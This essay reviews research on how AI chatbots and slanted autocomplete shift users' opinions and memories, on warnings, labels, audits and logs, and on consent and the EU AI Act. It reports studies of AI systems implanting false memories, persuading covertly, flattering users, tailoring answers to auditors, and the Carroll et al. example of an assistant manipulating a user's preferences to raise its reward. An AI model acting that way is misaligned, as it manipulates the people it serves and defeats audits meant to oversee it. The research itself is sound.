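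Participants' accounts suggest that they used both memory and inference. More than half said that cues such as tone, grammar or British and American spelling had sometimes helped them decide where a sentence came from. Zindulka and colleagues argue that memory must still have played a large part, because participants identified the sentences' sources correctly around 80% to 90% of the time, whereas people in other studies can identify AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, since recognising one's own writing is easier than telling a stranger's from a machine's. The lower recognition of AI-assisted work is better evidence that using the chatbot weakened people's memories, because a habit of claiming ideas as one's own wouldn't produce it.

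Researchers could test how much the sentence misled people by showing half of the participants only the original keywords in the second session and the other half only the sentence. If accuracy for AI ideas that people wrote up themselves rose well above 50% with the keywords alone, the sentence would have been the main problem.

It probably wouldn't remove the error completely. Perfect and Stark's students recalled their ideas with only the object's name in front of them, and they still claimed more of the ideas they had improved. Developing an idea seems to leave a misleading memory even without text to prompt it.

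### Knowing about the AI but not naming it

People may leave an AI's contribution unmentioned even when they remember it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had people produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a blog-style website. In the first of two studies, 30 people each made four postcards. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in one that GPT-3 had drafted, chose one from three AI drafts, and accepted one AI draft unchanged. They then filled in an author field, where they could enter anyone or anything.

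Draxler and colleagues also asked participants whom each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI". Participants generally didn't think they owned the AI's text, yet they often didn't name the AI as an author. The more they could influence a text, the more it felt like theirs. It made no difference whether the researchers had trained the AI on a participant's own writing or only said that they had.

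A second study, with 96 people, compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more likely to feel that a text belonged to the human ghostwriter than to the AI, and the gap between whom they felt owned the text and whom they named as its author was also larger with the human. People are therefore reluctant to share credit with human ghostwriters too. Leaving an assistant's name off a postcard to a friend is a minor deception, and people might be more open in a job application or a newspaper article.

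What people publicly declare about their use of AI is therefore a poor test of what they remember. Someone who says an argument is her own may sincerely believe it, or may know that a chatbot supplied it and not think that worth mentioning. Zindulka and colleagues note that both possibilities will make voluntary disclosure less accurate, particularly when an editor or a court asks for it months later. A saved record could settle what the AI wrote.

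### When a chatbot's suggestion becomes a memory

People may also mistake an AI's suggestion for something they saw. Long before chatbots, psychologists found that details mentioned during questioning could later appear in a witness's memory of the event. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested whether a chatbot could create false memories more effectively than a questionnaire. The chatbot interviewed people about a robbery, asked misleading questions, and could tell them their wrong answers were right. It kept suggesting false details, such as a tattoo on one of the robbers, even to people who said they weren't sure.

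Immediately afterwards, the false-memory rate was 36.4% with the chatbot, 26.8% with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and 21.6% with a survey containing misleading questions. The first chatbot's rate was nearly three times the control group's.

A week later, the false memory rate was 36.8% for the chatbot and 29.2% for the survey. The false memories from the chatbot had lasted, but the gap had narrowed from about 15 points to 8 because the survey's rate had risen. Measuring only on the first day would have overstated the longer-term difference.

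This is a more serious mistake than forgetting which of two people had an idea. A witness who believes she saw a tattoo that only the chatbot mentioned has little reason to discount it, because seeing it herself looks like the best possible evidence. But the study used a chatbot designed to mislead people about details of a single event. It doesn't show that ordinary conversations create false memories, or that people invent experiences to support a new political opinion.

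### From the source of an idea to the cause of an opinion

In Zindulka and colleagues' study, some people took ideas from the AI and wrote their own sentences about them. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed did much the same, often rewording a suggestion but keeping its main idea. If Zindulka and colleagues' memory results also apply to these writers, many of them would have remembered the AI's point about social media as their own within a week.

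Several differences make it hard to know how well the results carry over. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately chose problems that wouldn't provoke strong emotions or seem opinionated. People may remember better where they heard a striking argument about the death penalty than where they got the idea of promoting eco-friendly packaging. Participants also produced 40 ideas in a little over an hour, alternating between working alone and using the chatbot, which is more confusing than having one conversation about immigration. On the other hand, the chatbot sat in a separate panel and participants had to copy from it. Autocomplete suggestions appear inside the sentence a person is writing, so she has fewer clues later to tell them apart from her own words. People also often need to remember where an idea came from for longer than a week.

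Remembering the source of an idea is different from knowing what caused an attitude. Suppose a chatbot tells a resident that banning cars would make the buses faster, and a month later she supports the ban more strongly. She may remember that the chatbot told her about the buses but wrongly think this changed her mind, when the actual cause was a newspaper series on air pollution. Or she may think the point about buses was her own and still say, correctly, that talking with the chatbot won her over.

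Forgetting the source can still matter. If the resident later learns that a bus company paid for the chatbot, she has reason to reconsider what it told her, but she won't know to reconsider an argument she believes is her own. Unlike in the sleeper effect, she may forget the source before she has any reason to distrust it.

Researchers could test this directly by asking people, weeks after an AI had shifted their opinions, what had influenced their view. The question should be open-ended at first, because a list that included "a chatbot" would remind people of the conversation. Researchers could then show them several arguments, some of which the chatbot had used, and ask where they first came across each one. The control group's answers would again serve as a baseline. Comparing answers to the two questions would show whether people who remember where the arguments came from are also more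 likely to recognise the chatbot's influence on their opinion.

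## Do warnings, labels and corrections help?

People don't reliably remember where their views came from, so they may need outside help. Someone could warn them before they talk with an AI, label its words as they read, correct its errors afterwards, or keep a record of what it contributed. Any of these might weaken the AI's influence or make it easier to trace, but a measure that does one won't necessarily do the other.

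### Warnings before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning, a few sentences long, that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting position, or in a random direction if they had started near the middle.

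Across both experiments, people who saw a warning changed their views 48% less than people who didn't (confidence interval 37% to 59%). This was a modest reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

No group had a neutral conversation, so the 48% is a share of all the movement in the unwarned group, including any drift back towards the middle of the scale. A warning wouldn't stop that drift. Suppose unwarned people moved 8 points and warned people moved 4, with 2 points in each group coming from drift. Total movement would have halved, but persuasion would have fallen from 6 points to 2. The warning may therefore have worked better than the 48% suggests.

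Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take. This made no detectable difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave 2,144 Americans different messages before a conversation with ChatGPT. Each participant held a belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

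A message that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts had no detectable effect. A message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed reduced persuasion by 23%. Adding a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, and details of his donations or public statements, increased the reduction to 28%. Among people who saw this last version, 22% abandoned their original belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who saw no message.

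These warnings made people less likely to accept accurate information. Someone who distrusts everything a chatbot says will resist its good arguments along with its bad ones, so a smaller change in views isn't always better.

### Why some warnings fail

Unlike the successful warnings, the one in the autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't measurably reduce the shift in people's views, and neither did a debriefing. A warning about flattery also failed in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who weren't warned, but were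 about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

| Warning | What the AI did | Effect on its influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI can be prompted to persuade or manipulate (Orchinik and Rand) | Argued about politics | Fell by about half |
| AI may be biased despite its designers' efforts (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Argued about economics | No detectable change |
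| ChatGPT may favour the party you oppose (same study) | Argued about economics | Fell by 23% to 28% |
| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Took the user's side in a conflict | No detectable change |
| The AI will be biased (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Suggested text as people wrote | No detectable change |

Naming the AI's side can't fully explain why some warnings work, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked without it. Giving people a reason for suspicion, such as manipulation or loyalty to a rival party, may matter more. A notice that the designers are working on the problem may reassure people instead. Mor Naaman told Scientific American that his team had warned the autocomplete users "to be careful" about bias, which is less alarming than a warning that the AI is trying to manipulate them.

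Whether warnings help probably also depends on the kind of influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had seen the strongest message wrote more and argued back more. A person can argue back against a chatbot that defends tax policy, but if a chatbot flatters her, she would have to argue against herself. A person using autocomplete can reject a suggested sentence, but that doesn't restore the idea she might have had without it.

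The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect even a halving of the effect. The clearest test would give the same warning to people who chat with an AI and to people who write with its suggestions, with enough people in each group to detect a halving.

A longer lesson can also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and were then less susceptible to persuasive AI. Their self-rated knowledge of AI improved, but this didn't explain why they were harder to persuade.

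None of these results shows that a warning helps people notice a change in their own views. Warnings can prompt people to look for an attempt at persuasion, but that is only the first step in tracing its influence. The flattery experiment shows how a warning could backfire, because someone who trusts a chatbot less may assume it influences her less. The researchers also didn't test whether a warning still helps weeks later, when the user has probably stopped thinking about it.

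### Labels during the conversation

A label identifies the source of a message but doesn't necessarily give people a reason to distrust that source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, almost everyone who saw an AI label believed it, while only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The label made people much more likely to know the source, at least on the day they read the message.

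The AI label did little to weaken the messages, which moved support for a policy by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from about −1.7 to 2.0 points, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, chosen policies that people seldom discuss, and described the source as an "expert AI model". A label might do more if the argument were weak or the AI had a poor reputation.

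This isn't necessarily a failure. If a chatbot says that a town's buses spend a third of their time in traffic, and a reader checks the claim and finds it true, she has no reason to ignore it when judging a car ban just because a machine wrote it. The label still helps her decide whether to check.

Labels seem to matter more when people have to trust the source. In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, so learning that an AI made it removes that evidence, whereas an argument can still be sound if an AI wrote it.

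*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently if they think they are talking to a human. The researchers used GPT-4o to try to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and what people were told made no significant difference.

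The researchers never explicitly said the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of people in that group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was similar when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

By contrast, a later experiment found that a chatbot changed people's beliefs less when they knew it was an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people in the United States and Britain. Compared with a neutral conversation, belief in the theories fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a student, journalist or trainee social worker. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

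Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or had become warier of it in general by the time of their study. But they excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and made no matching exclusion in the AI-label group. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, including them would have cut the human label's effect to roughly 9 points, close to the AI label's. Part of the gap may therefore come from removing the most suspicious people from only one group.

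If the gap is real, honestly labelling AI messages would make some of them less persuasive, including useful corrections about health. Dishonest persuaders would also have a reason to pose as humans.

### Corrections after the conversation

In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and the researchers then tried to reverse the effect. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for a theory that the participant was unsure about, and raised belief in it by an average of 13.6 points out of 100.

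Afterwards, participants read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o. The researchers had given it the whole earlier conversation, including the first AI's hidden instructions, and told it to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

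The participants would have had little reason to seek a correction themselves. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than the other group rated the arguments of an AI that argued against a theory. The two groups considered their AIs about equally unbiased.

A correction can push belief below its starting point. The second AI argued against the theory, and such conversations reduce belief even in people whom no AI has misled. The extra drop is welcome when the theory is false, but on a contested policy such as the car ban, a correction could replace one slant with another.

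Everyone the AI had argued towards a theory received both the disclosure and the rebuttal, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. The failed autocomplete debriefing disclosed the bias but included no conversation rebutting the arguments, so the rebuttal may matter more, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A better design would randomly assign people to receive the disclosure, the rebuttal, both or neither, and survey them again a month later.

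The timing also favoured the correction, because the new beliefs were only minutes old. When a belief survives after the evidence that produced it is discredited, psychologists call this belief perseverance. The resident whose chatbot told her that a car ban would speed up the buses might spend the next month noticing every bus stuck behind a delivery van and mentioning the problem to her neighbours. If she then learns that a bus company paid for the chatbot, she can discount what it told her, but she still remembers the vans and the conversations. These feel like independent evidence, although she might never have noticed the vans or raised the problem without the chatbot.

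Rebutting false claims also helps less when the AI has misled someone with true ones. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A correction would then have to supply the missing context, which is harder than identifying a false statement.

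Some evidence suggests that corrective conversations have lasting effects. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested them in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, some but not all analyses showed lower belief in other conspiracy theories. The participants hadn't got their original beliefs from an AI in the experiment, so the result doesn't show how long a correction of AI persuasion would last.

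### Records of what the AI contributed

A correction tailored to the original conversation needs a record of that conversation. Chatbots often keep a history, but a finished document usually doesn't show which parts came from an AI. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes a running measure of the AI's share of a draft, faint marks on passages it wrote, and a revision history that separates writers' own edits from the AI suggestions they accepted.

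Researchers have built tools with similar aims. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) cites HaLLMark, which uses an interactive display to show where text came from, and *Who Asked for This?* (2026) cites DraftMarks, which shows traces of the writing process. These tools would make it easier for people to tell what came from AI, which Zindulka and colleagues' participants often got wrong a week later.

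Recording who typed each word isn't enough to trace an AI's influence. If a writer puts an AI's idea in her own words, a log of the text will show the whole sentence as hers. A complete log would also need to include the suggestions she saw and rejected.

Where no log exists, software can try to infer the source of the ideas. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector tested on 50 stories that people wrote from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the original text. It classified 68% of them as having AI ideas, while Pangram, a detector that analyzes wording, flagged only 8%. When an AI had written documents from human ideas, IdeaLens correctly attributed the ideas to a human in 94.7% of cases. However, a borrowed plot may be easier to detect than one borrowed argument in an essay.

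*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) takes another approach, comparing what a person gave an AI with what the AI wrote. When an AI writes a review of a research paper from a person's notes, the method requires keeping those notes. It credits the insight in a sentence to the person if the sentence follows from the notes and to the AI if it doesn't, with a mixed category for cases in between.

Even a perfect log of what someone saw and used would not show how it affected her attitudes. She may have accepted ten suggested sentences because she already agreed with them, or rejected them all and still changed her mind. A tool could help by recording her opinion, with the date, before she starts. She could then see, for example, that her support for a car ban had risen from 50 to 62 and that she had discussed it with a chatbot in between. She still couldn't tell whether the chatbot caused the change.

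A user's own log would also normally leave out hidden instructions. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants could have reread every sentence about universal basic income without learning that the chatbot was instructed to argue against them.

### Audits of a chatbot's answers

Outsiders can look for a slant by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. An audit like this could reveal that a chatbot's answers about a candidate changed after an update, which a single user would probably not notice.

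Auditors first have to separate real change from random variation, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a row. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran two prompts on five chatbot set-ups every day for 30 days, and repeated each one immediately in a new chat. If answers differ no more between days than between two runs on the same day, there is little evidence of a trend. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that found a small drift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 36 weeks, often when a new version came out.

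A chatbot may also answer an auditor differently from other users. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's audit score may partly reflect who the model infers is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a researcher varied the user's stated politics across 7,500 conversations with six systems. On abortion, GPT adapted its answers to every kind of user, while Grok did so only for conservatives.

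Auditors therefore need to pose as a range of users and compare the results, because averaging across users can hide the influence. The covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment opposed each user's own position, so its answers could have looked balanced on average. Auditors would also have needed to hold long, ordinary conversations about jobs or taxes to catch it.

Such an audit could warn the public that a chatbot tries to change people's minds, and might lead its maker to stop it from doing so. A user who wants to know what the chatbot told her would still need a log of her own conversations, ideally with the answers it gave people with other views to compare with.

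## Can people consent to influence they cannot trace?

Consent depends on what people agree to beforehand, not on what they can learn afterwards from a log or an audit of what an AI did. People can agree in advance to influence they won't notice at the time, as long as they know what it is for and which way it will push their views. People who accept the terms of a writing tool or chatbot usually don't know either of these things.

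### What a user agrees to

Much of the thinking about consent comes from medicine, where consent separates surgery from assault. Ethicists usually give four conditions for it to be valid:

- The surgeon tells the patient the relevant facts, including the risks and the alternatives (disclosure).
- The patient grasps what she has heard (understanding).
- Nobody forces or tricks her into agreeing (voluntariness).
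- She gives permission for this operation, which is more than failing to object (authorisation).

They normally add that the patient must be capable of making the decision.

A user who switches on autocomplete agrees to some influence, since she wants suggestions, expects them to affect her wording and can reject each one. But as the philosopher Onora O'Neill has pointed out, agreeing to something under one description doesn't mean agreeing to it under every other. The user agreed to receive help with phrasing, but the same suggestions may also form a series of arguments against the death penalty, which she wasn't asked about.

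A company could ask users to accept broader terms, such as "suggestions may reflect particular viewpoints". Users would know that some influence was possible, but not on which topics, in which direction or for whose benefit. Accepting those terms would not be consent to a specific influence, just as signing a form that says "treatment" is not consent to losing a kidney.

People can consent to influence without approving each effect on their opinions, though. A subscriber to a conservative newspaper knows which way it leans, can allow for that as she reads, and can cancel. If a writing assistant came with an equally plain statement of its leaning, a user's general consent could reasonably cover a shift in her views in that direction.

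People can even consent to influence they can't perceive. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The Commission doesn't regard this as manipulative if the system is open about what it does and users freely agree to it. Someone learning Spanish this way doesn't perceive the stimuli, but she chose the goal and can check whether her Spanish has improved.

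Consent is less voluntary when an employer requires the tool or an email program turns it on by default. Withdrawing consent is a bigger problem. A patient can stop taking tablets if she dislikes their effects, but most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the slanted suggestions were balanced, so they would have had no reason to stop using them. Stopping also wouldn't undo any shift in their views that had already happened.

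### Was the influence hidden?

A lack of consent doesn't settle whether the new view is the person's own, since nobody consents to most of what shapes them in childhood. One way to decide is to look at how the influence worked. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader openly offers reasons and a coercer openly makes the alternatives unbearable, so in both cases the person knows what she is responding to. A manipulator bypasses her judgement without her knowledge, often by exploiting a weakness. They cite a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

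*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three authors, argues that such practices can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. By this standard, a manipulated person has grounds for complaint even if she ends up with a sensible opinion.

This test works fairly well for untraceable influence because it concerns the moment of influence, not what the person remembers later. If someone attends a public debate and has forgotten it a year later, nobody hid anything from her. With slanted autocomplete, the user can see the suggested words, but the instruction behind them is hidden. An outsider who has the instruction can tell that it was hidden, even if the user never does.

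The test is harder to apply when nobody intended the influence. Susser and colleagues write about the *use* of technology to influence people covertly, which suggests that someone means to influence them. When a language model picks up a slant from its training text, nobody chose that slant, and the model's maker may be as unaware of it as the users are.

Some philosophers also deny that manipulation has to be hidden. A relative, for example, can openly use guilt to manipulate someone. One rival account defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer wants a result but doesn't care whether the other person gets good reasons for it. This would cover a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking and never checks how it affects their opinions.

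### Would she reject the view if she knew its history?

The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she wouldn't have resisted the way it developed had she been paying attention to it. She has to be thinking reasonably clearly, and the process mustn't have damaged her ability to reflect. Otherwise, a desire produced by successful brainwashing would count as her own. In later work, Christman described the relevant reaction as alienation, a sense that she can't accept a trait as hers once she knows where it came from. The idea extends naturally to opinions.

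The answer can differ between people with the same history. Two doctors might each learn that their parents had quietly steered them towards medicine. One is grateful, and the other feels the career was never really her choice. The test allows a different answer for each of them, while a rule about hidden influence would treat both cases the same way.

But people can't apply this test unless they know how they came to hold the view. Someone who has put a chatbot's idea into her own words may well remember it as her own a week later. If she then asks herself how she came to favour a car ban, she will examine a false history, find nothing wrong with it and keep the view.

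A log, an audit or an admission by the company could show part of what happened, but not whether the tool changed a user's mind. She can still answer the question "If a tool with this slant led me to this view, would I stand by it?" using only facts about the tool. She could also answer it before using the tool, which would bring the test close to ordinary consent.

People can also hear the history of how a view was influenced and not apply it to themselves. In the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most participants denied any influence, so many may have heard the debriefing as a fact about other people. The debriefing didn't measurably reduce the shift in views, but this doesn't show that participants endorsed their views in light of that history. Keeping a view passes Christman's test only if the person accepts that the history might be her own.

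### Does she endorse the view now?

A simpler approach is to ignore how a person came to hold a view and ask whether she stands by it on reflection. This idea is associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued that what matters about a desire is whether the person wants to be moved by it. It is appealing for views nobody can trace. A woman raised in a religion may have had no choice about it as a child, but if she has thought about it as an adult and still believes, it seems wrong to say the faith isn't hers.

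A person's approval of an influence is hard to rely on because the influence may have changed the standards she judges by. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person unknowingly adjusts to what is available. If asked, the fox would sincerely endorse his dislike of the grapes. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, where the person knows what she is doing and why.

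An AI can bring about a similar adjustment, and may have an incentive to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her, and she ends up happy with an unhealthy diet. By then she approves of everything the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it when she gave the original instruction.

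Carroll and colleagues define this conflict formally. A standard model of a decision-making AI has one fixed reward function, which scores each action. In their version, the person's state of mind, θ, can change, and each state has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's actions affect the next θ as well as the outside world. A conflict exists when no single plan is best under the reward functions of all the states of mind the person could reach, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

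In the paper's example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories and never wants to see them, even if he later becomes a believer. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and then always wants to see them. Suppose the AI is scored at each step by what Bob wants at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 because he hates it, and each later one scores +100, so the total after three steps is +100. For any run longer than two steps, the AI gets the highest score by converting him.

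Giving the original Bob the final say doesn't solve the problem either. If he had started out believing in conspiracy theories, an AI that served his initial preferences would keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that encourages a man's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them on the first day. They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each one either allowed some undesirable influence or made the AI so cautious that it would often do nothing.

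We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. Suppose Bob hates exercise, and the AI nags him into joining a running club that he comes to love. His earlier self objects and his later self approves, as in the earlier story, but most people would be happier with this result. The difference must depend on something other than his approval, such as how the AI changed his mind or whether the change was good for him.

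Most shifts in AI experiments are far smaller than Bob's. Someone whose support for a policy has risen by a few points still has nearly all her old values to judge it by, so her endorsement counts for something, especially if she can answer objections to the view. Her endorsement counts for less if the same influence also gave her the reasons she uses to defend the view.

### Most views have no traceable source

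Most people who know that smoking causes cancer can't say where they learned it. They also can't say where they got their manners, their taste in music or much of their politics. If a view counted as someone's own only when they could trace it, hardly anyone would have views of their own.

A good argument is also still good when people forget who made it. If banning cars would speed up the buses, that is a reason for the ban whether a chatbot or a neighbour points it out. The people whom an AI talked out of a conspiracy theory were better informed afterwards, and would remain so if they forgot the conversation.

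This argument refutes any general rule that untraceable views are second-hand. It is a weaker defence of slanted tools, because they influence people partly through what they leave out. Someone who has forgotten that her arguments all came from one source has less reason to look for the missing side.

Critics of AI influence can also reply that it differs from the ordinary kind in intent, scale and control. Each reply is partly right.

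The first is that someone planned the influence, which is true of a hidden instruction but not of a neighbour's offhand remark. But parents, teachers and preachers also plan to shape people's views, often without explaining how, and an accidental bias can move someone just as far as a deliberate one. Intent is a good reason to blame the company, though it matters less to whether the resident should keep her opinion.

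Scale matters because one tool can push many people the same way. Suppose 10,000 residents each talk to a different friend, who moves their opinion 10 points in a random direction. Most shifts cancel out, and the average opinion typically moves about 0.1 points. If all 10,000 instead use one assistant that moves each of them one point in the same direction, the average moves one point. That could matter in a close referendum, even though no individual would notice the shift. But newspapers and school textbooks also push many people the same way, and real friends in one town often share opinions. Scale is more a reason to worry about the vote than about whether any one voter's opinion is her own.

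The reply based on control is that a few firms can change what their tools say overnight, without telling anyone. People in a town with one newspaper can at least see what it printed, whereas a chatbot may tell each user something different. Competition between AI companies helps, but only if people know they have a reason to switch. The reply based on control seems the strongest of the three, because it concerns users' ability to correct the influence. It supports making companies disclose the instructions they give their tools and open those tools to audits, but it doesn't show that everything people learned from them belongs to someone else.

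### The same shift by three routes

Suppose the argument that the buses will be faster raises a resident's support for the car ban from 50 to 62. In the first version, she debates the ban with a chatbot that has told her it will argue in favour. In the second, a bus company has secretly paid for her autocomplete to favour the ban. In the third, her autocomplete favours the ban because its training text happened to include many articles by city planners, and nobody has noticed.

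| | Was the influence hidden? | Would she reject the view if she knew its history? | Does she endorse it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open debate with a chatbot | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Autocomplete slanted for a bus company | Yes | Perhaps, but she doesn't know it | Yes |
| Autocomplete with an unintended bias | She couldn't see the slant, but nobody concealed it | Hard to say, and nobody may know the history | Yes |

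She ends up with the same opinion and the same argument for it in all three versions, so we can't use her present endorsement to tell them apart. Under the test for hidden influence, the bus company's influence is unacceptable and the debate's is acceptable, but the accident's is unclear.

Christman's test best fits the differences between the cases. If she learned about the bus company, she might drop the view, or check the claim about the buses and keep it. The city planners' influence might not bother her, or she might feel that 12 points is a large gain to come from an accident of training. But these are the two cases in which she doesn't know the history she needs to apply the test, and in the second the AI company may not know it either. So the test is most useful when somebody else has a duty to look for the history and tell her.

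Consent also works differently in the two autocomplete cases. A company that has looked for biases and found none can honestly warn users that the tool "may have biases we haven't found." Users can accept that risk, much as patients accept the risk of unknown side effects. The same warning would be misleading if the company had chosen the bias itself.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

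The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Companies that break the ban in Article 5(1)(a) risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. Its guidelines aren't binding, as it explains in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the bans.

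A practice has to meet every condition in the article. The first is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. All three versions of the car-ban case meet this condition.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The open debate doesn't use one if the chatbot is accurate and frank about its aim, because the Commission treats open argument as lawful persuasion. Secretly slanted autocomplete fits "purposefully manipulative" best, since the company designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. It might also count as subliminal. The usual examples are images flashed too quickly to see, but the Commission's description also covers influence when people are unaware of how it works or how it affects their opinions.

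The unintended bias is a harder case. In the European Commission's view, a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from users' feedback. This has happened in simulations, where language models trained to win users' approval learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible, while behaving well with everyone else. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A general lean towards car bans looks more like incidental manipulation than a learned technique.

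Next, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must then take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. According to the guidelines, an informed decision includes knowing about "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Few users of slanted autocomplete would know about those effects. Distorting the way people form opinions can count, but the impairment has to be substantial, and a shift from 50 to 62 on a survey might not be enough. The resident would also have to act on the changed opinion, such as by voting.

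This condition suits untraceable influence in one respect, because authorities don't have to wait for the full effect. They can ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets. A regulator could therefore rely on a randomised experiment, and wouldn't need to prove what one resident would have thought without the tool.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, and the Commission mainly has in mind physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains the ban, also includes harm that builds up over time. But voting for a car ban doesn't injure anyone. Some shopkeepers might lose trade, but only through a long chain of events that includes a lawful public vote.

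So the article probably covers none of the three versions. It would be more likely to cover the second if the hidden instruction steered people towards a fraudulent investment or away from medical treatment they needed. It could also cover an unintended bias. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise. The provider meant no harm but took no precautions. In practice, the ban depends more on how badly people are hurt than on whether they could have known about the influence.

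*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also concludes that the threshold is high, and warns that judging influence on people's opinions and values will be subjective. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after the ban began, another article in the series reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

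The Act separately classes an AI system as high-risk if someone intends it to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. Such a system can go on the market only after a risk assessment. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* examines the Commission's draft guidelines on this category, which are due in final form by the end of 2026. The rules for these systems start to apply in December 2027.

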